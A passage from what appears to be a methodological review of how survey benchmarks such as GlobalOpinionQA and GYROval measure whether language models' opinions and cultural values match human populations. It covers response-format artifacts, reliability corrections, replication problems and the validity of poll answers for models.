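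This assumes that the errors are unrelated to people's opinions, and that respondents don't repeat a remembered answer when a topic comes up again. Predicting a question's quality also assumes that the question behaves like those in the past experiments. All the respondents in those experiments were people, so the prediction can't be applied to a model. The correction also doesn't change percentages, so it can't replace a better question in OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA.

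Suchecki and Florès used a simpler correction that covers only random error. The profiles of European respondents predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers and 73% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's. When they corrected these figures, using an assumed reliability of 0.70 for people and the model's consistency across repeated runs, the figures rose to 27% and 88%. Random error in people's answers therefore can't explain most of the gap.

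### Two studies of cultural values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether alignment with a culture is a stable property of a model. They put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale and varied whether the model replied with a number or the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effects of these changes often exceeded 0.114, the researchers' measure of how much 15 countries differ.

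The study's published formula multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. When the two formats have equal shares, this gives only half the real shift, so the instability may be larger than it looks. On the other hand, the study set the temperature to zero. A model that prefers one option by 51% to 49% then always gives that option, and a slight shift in that preference can reverse its answer. The study also didn't test the format changes on people.

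The study also found little support for two other common assumptions, that results on some cultural dimensions can be extrapolated to others and that prompts can reliably make models answer like people from a particular culture. Extrapolating produced nearly random clusters, and even optimized prompts did not work reliably.

Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 in Nigeria, and inferred preferences from the choices. Their main findings did not replicate in a later case study that also let models answer that they were indifferent. A researcher who tried both designs could publish whichever conclusion looked better, so the written plan has to list the versions.

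GYROval, the test by Didenko and colleagues, meets more of the protocol's reliability requirements. Didenko and colleagues found reliability statistics for only three of the 14 earlier instruments they reviewed. In their own test, they treat each scenario as the unit of analysis, so that repeated answers to one scenario don't count as independent evidence, and they compare the agreement between rankings with what random shuffling would produce. The models kept a similar order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

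An alignment score depends on levels, so stable rankings are not enough. If every model's share of secular choices rises from 50% to 70%, the ranking stays the same, but each model may now be closest to a different country. GYROval's scores are shares of choices rather than distances from a population's answers, so they can rank models but can't show whose values the models share. GYROval also kept the order of the options fixed, although its paper describes changing the order as the only workable remedy for models that return just text. With two options, asking in both orders would have doubled the number of queries.

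### Objections to the protocol

This work matters even when a benchmark has hundreds of questions, because artifacts may not average out. They can when the real gap is large and their direction varies at random. If the real gap is 20 points and an artifact adds 8 points to half the questions and subtracts 8 from the others, the average gap is still 20. But if the real gap is 2 points, the same artifact produces gaps of 10 points and 6 points in the opposite direction. The average size is then 8, which hides how closely the model matches the public. The direction often isn't random either. A model that prefers the letter A is pushed toward "A great deal" on every question that lists it first.

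Someone who simulates a survey may want human-like artifacts, because a model that reacted to a leading question as people do could reveal the flaw before fieldwork. Suchecki and Florès consider such pretesting a suitable use of simulated respondents. The reproduction design is the right one for pretesting, and removing the artifacts would make the model less useful. But the model's reactions must match people's in direction and size. Suchecki and Florès did not test this, since they kept the order of the options fixed and did not compare alternative wordings.

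A poll question may also be invalid for a model, even when a researcher asks it well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that surveys are carefully designed to get faithful answers from people and may not work in the same way for models. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task were below 0.3, and another in which the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

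The protocol does not remove this objection, because an answer without artifacts is still only an answer to a multiple-choice question. Rothschild and colleagues' first criterion, validity, requires separate evidence. For example, a researcher could check whether a model's poll answers predict the slant of the speeches it helps users write on the same issue. Without such evidence, the score supports claims only about how the model answers poll questions.
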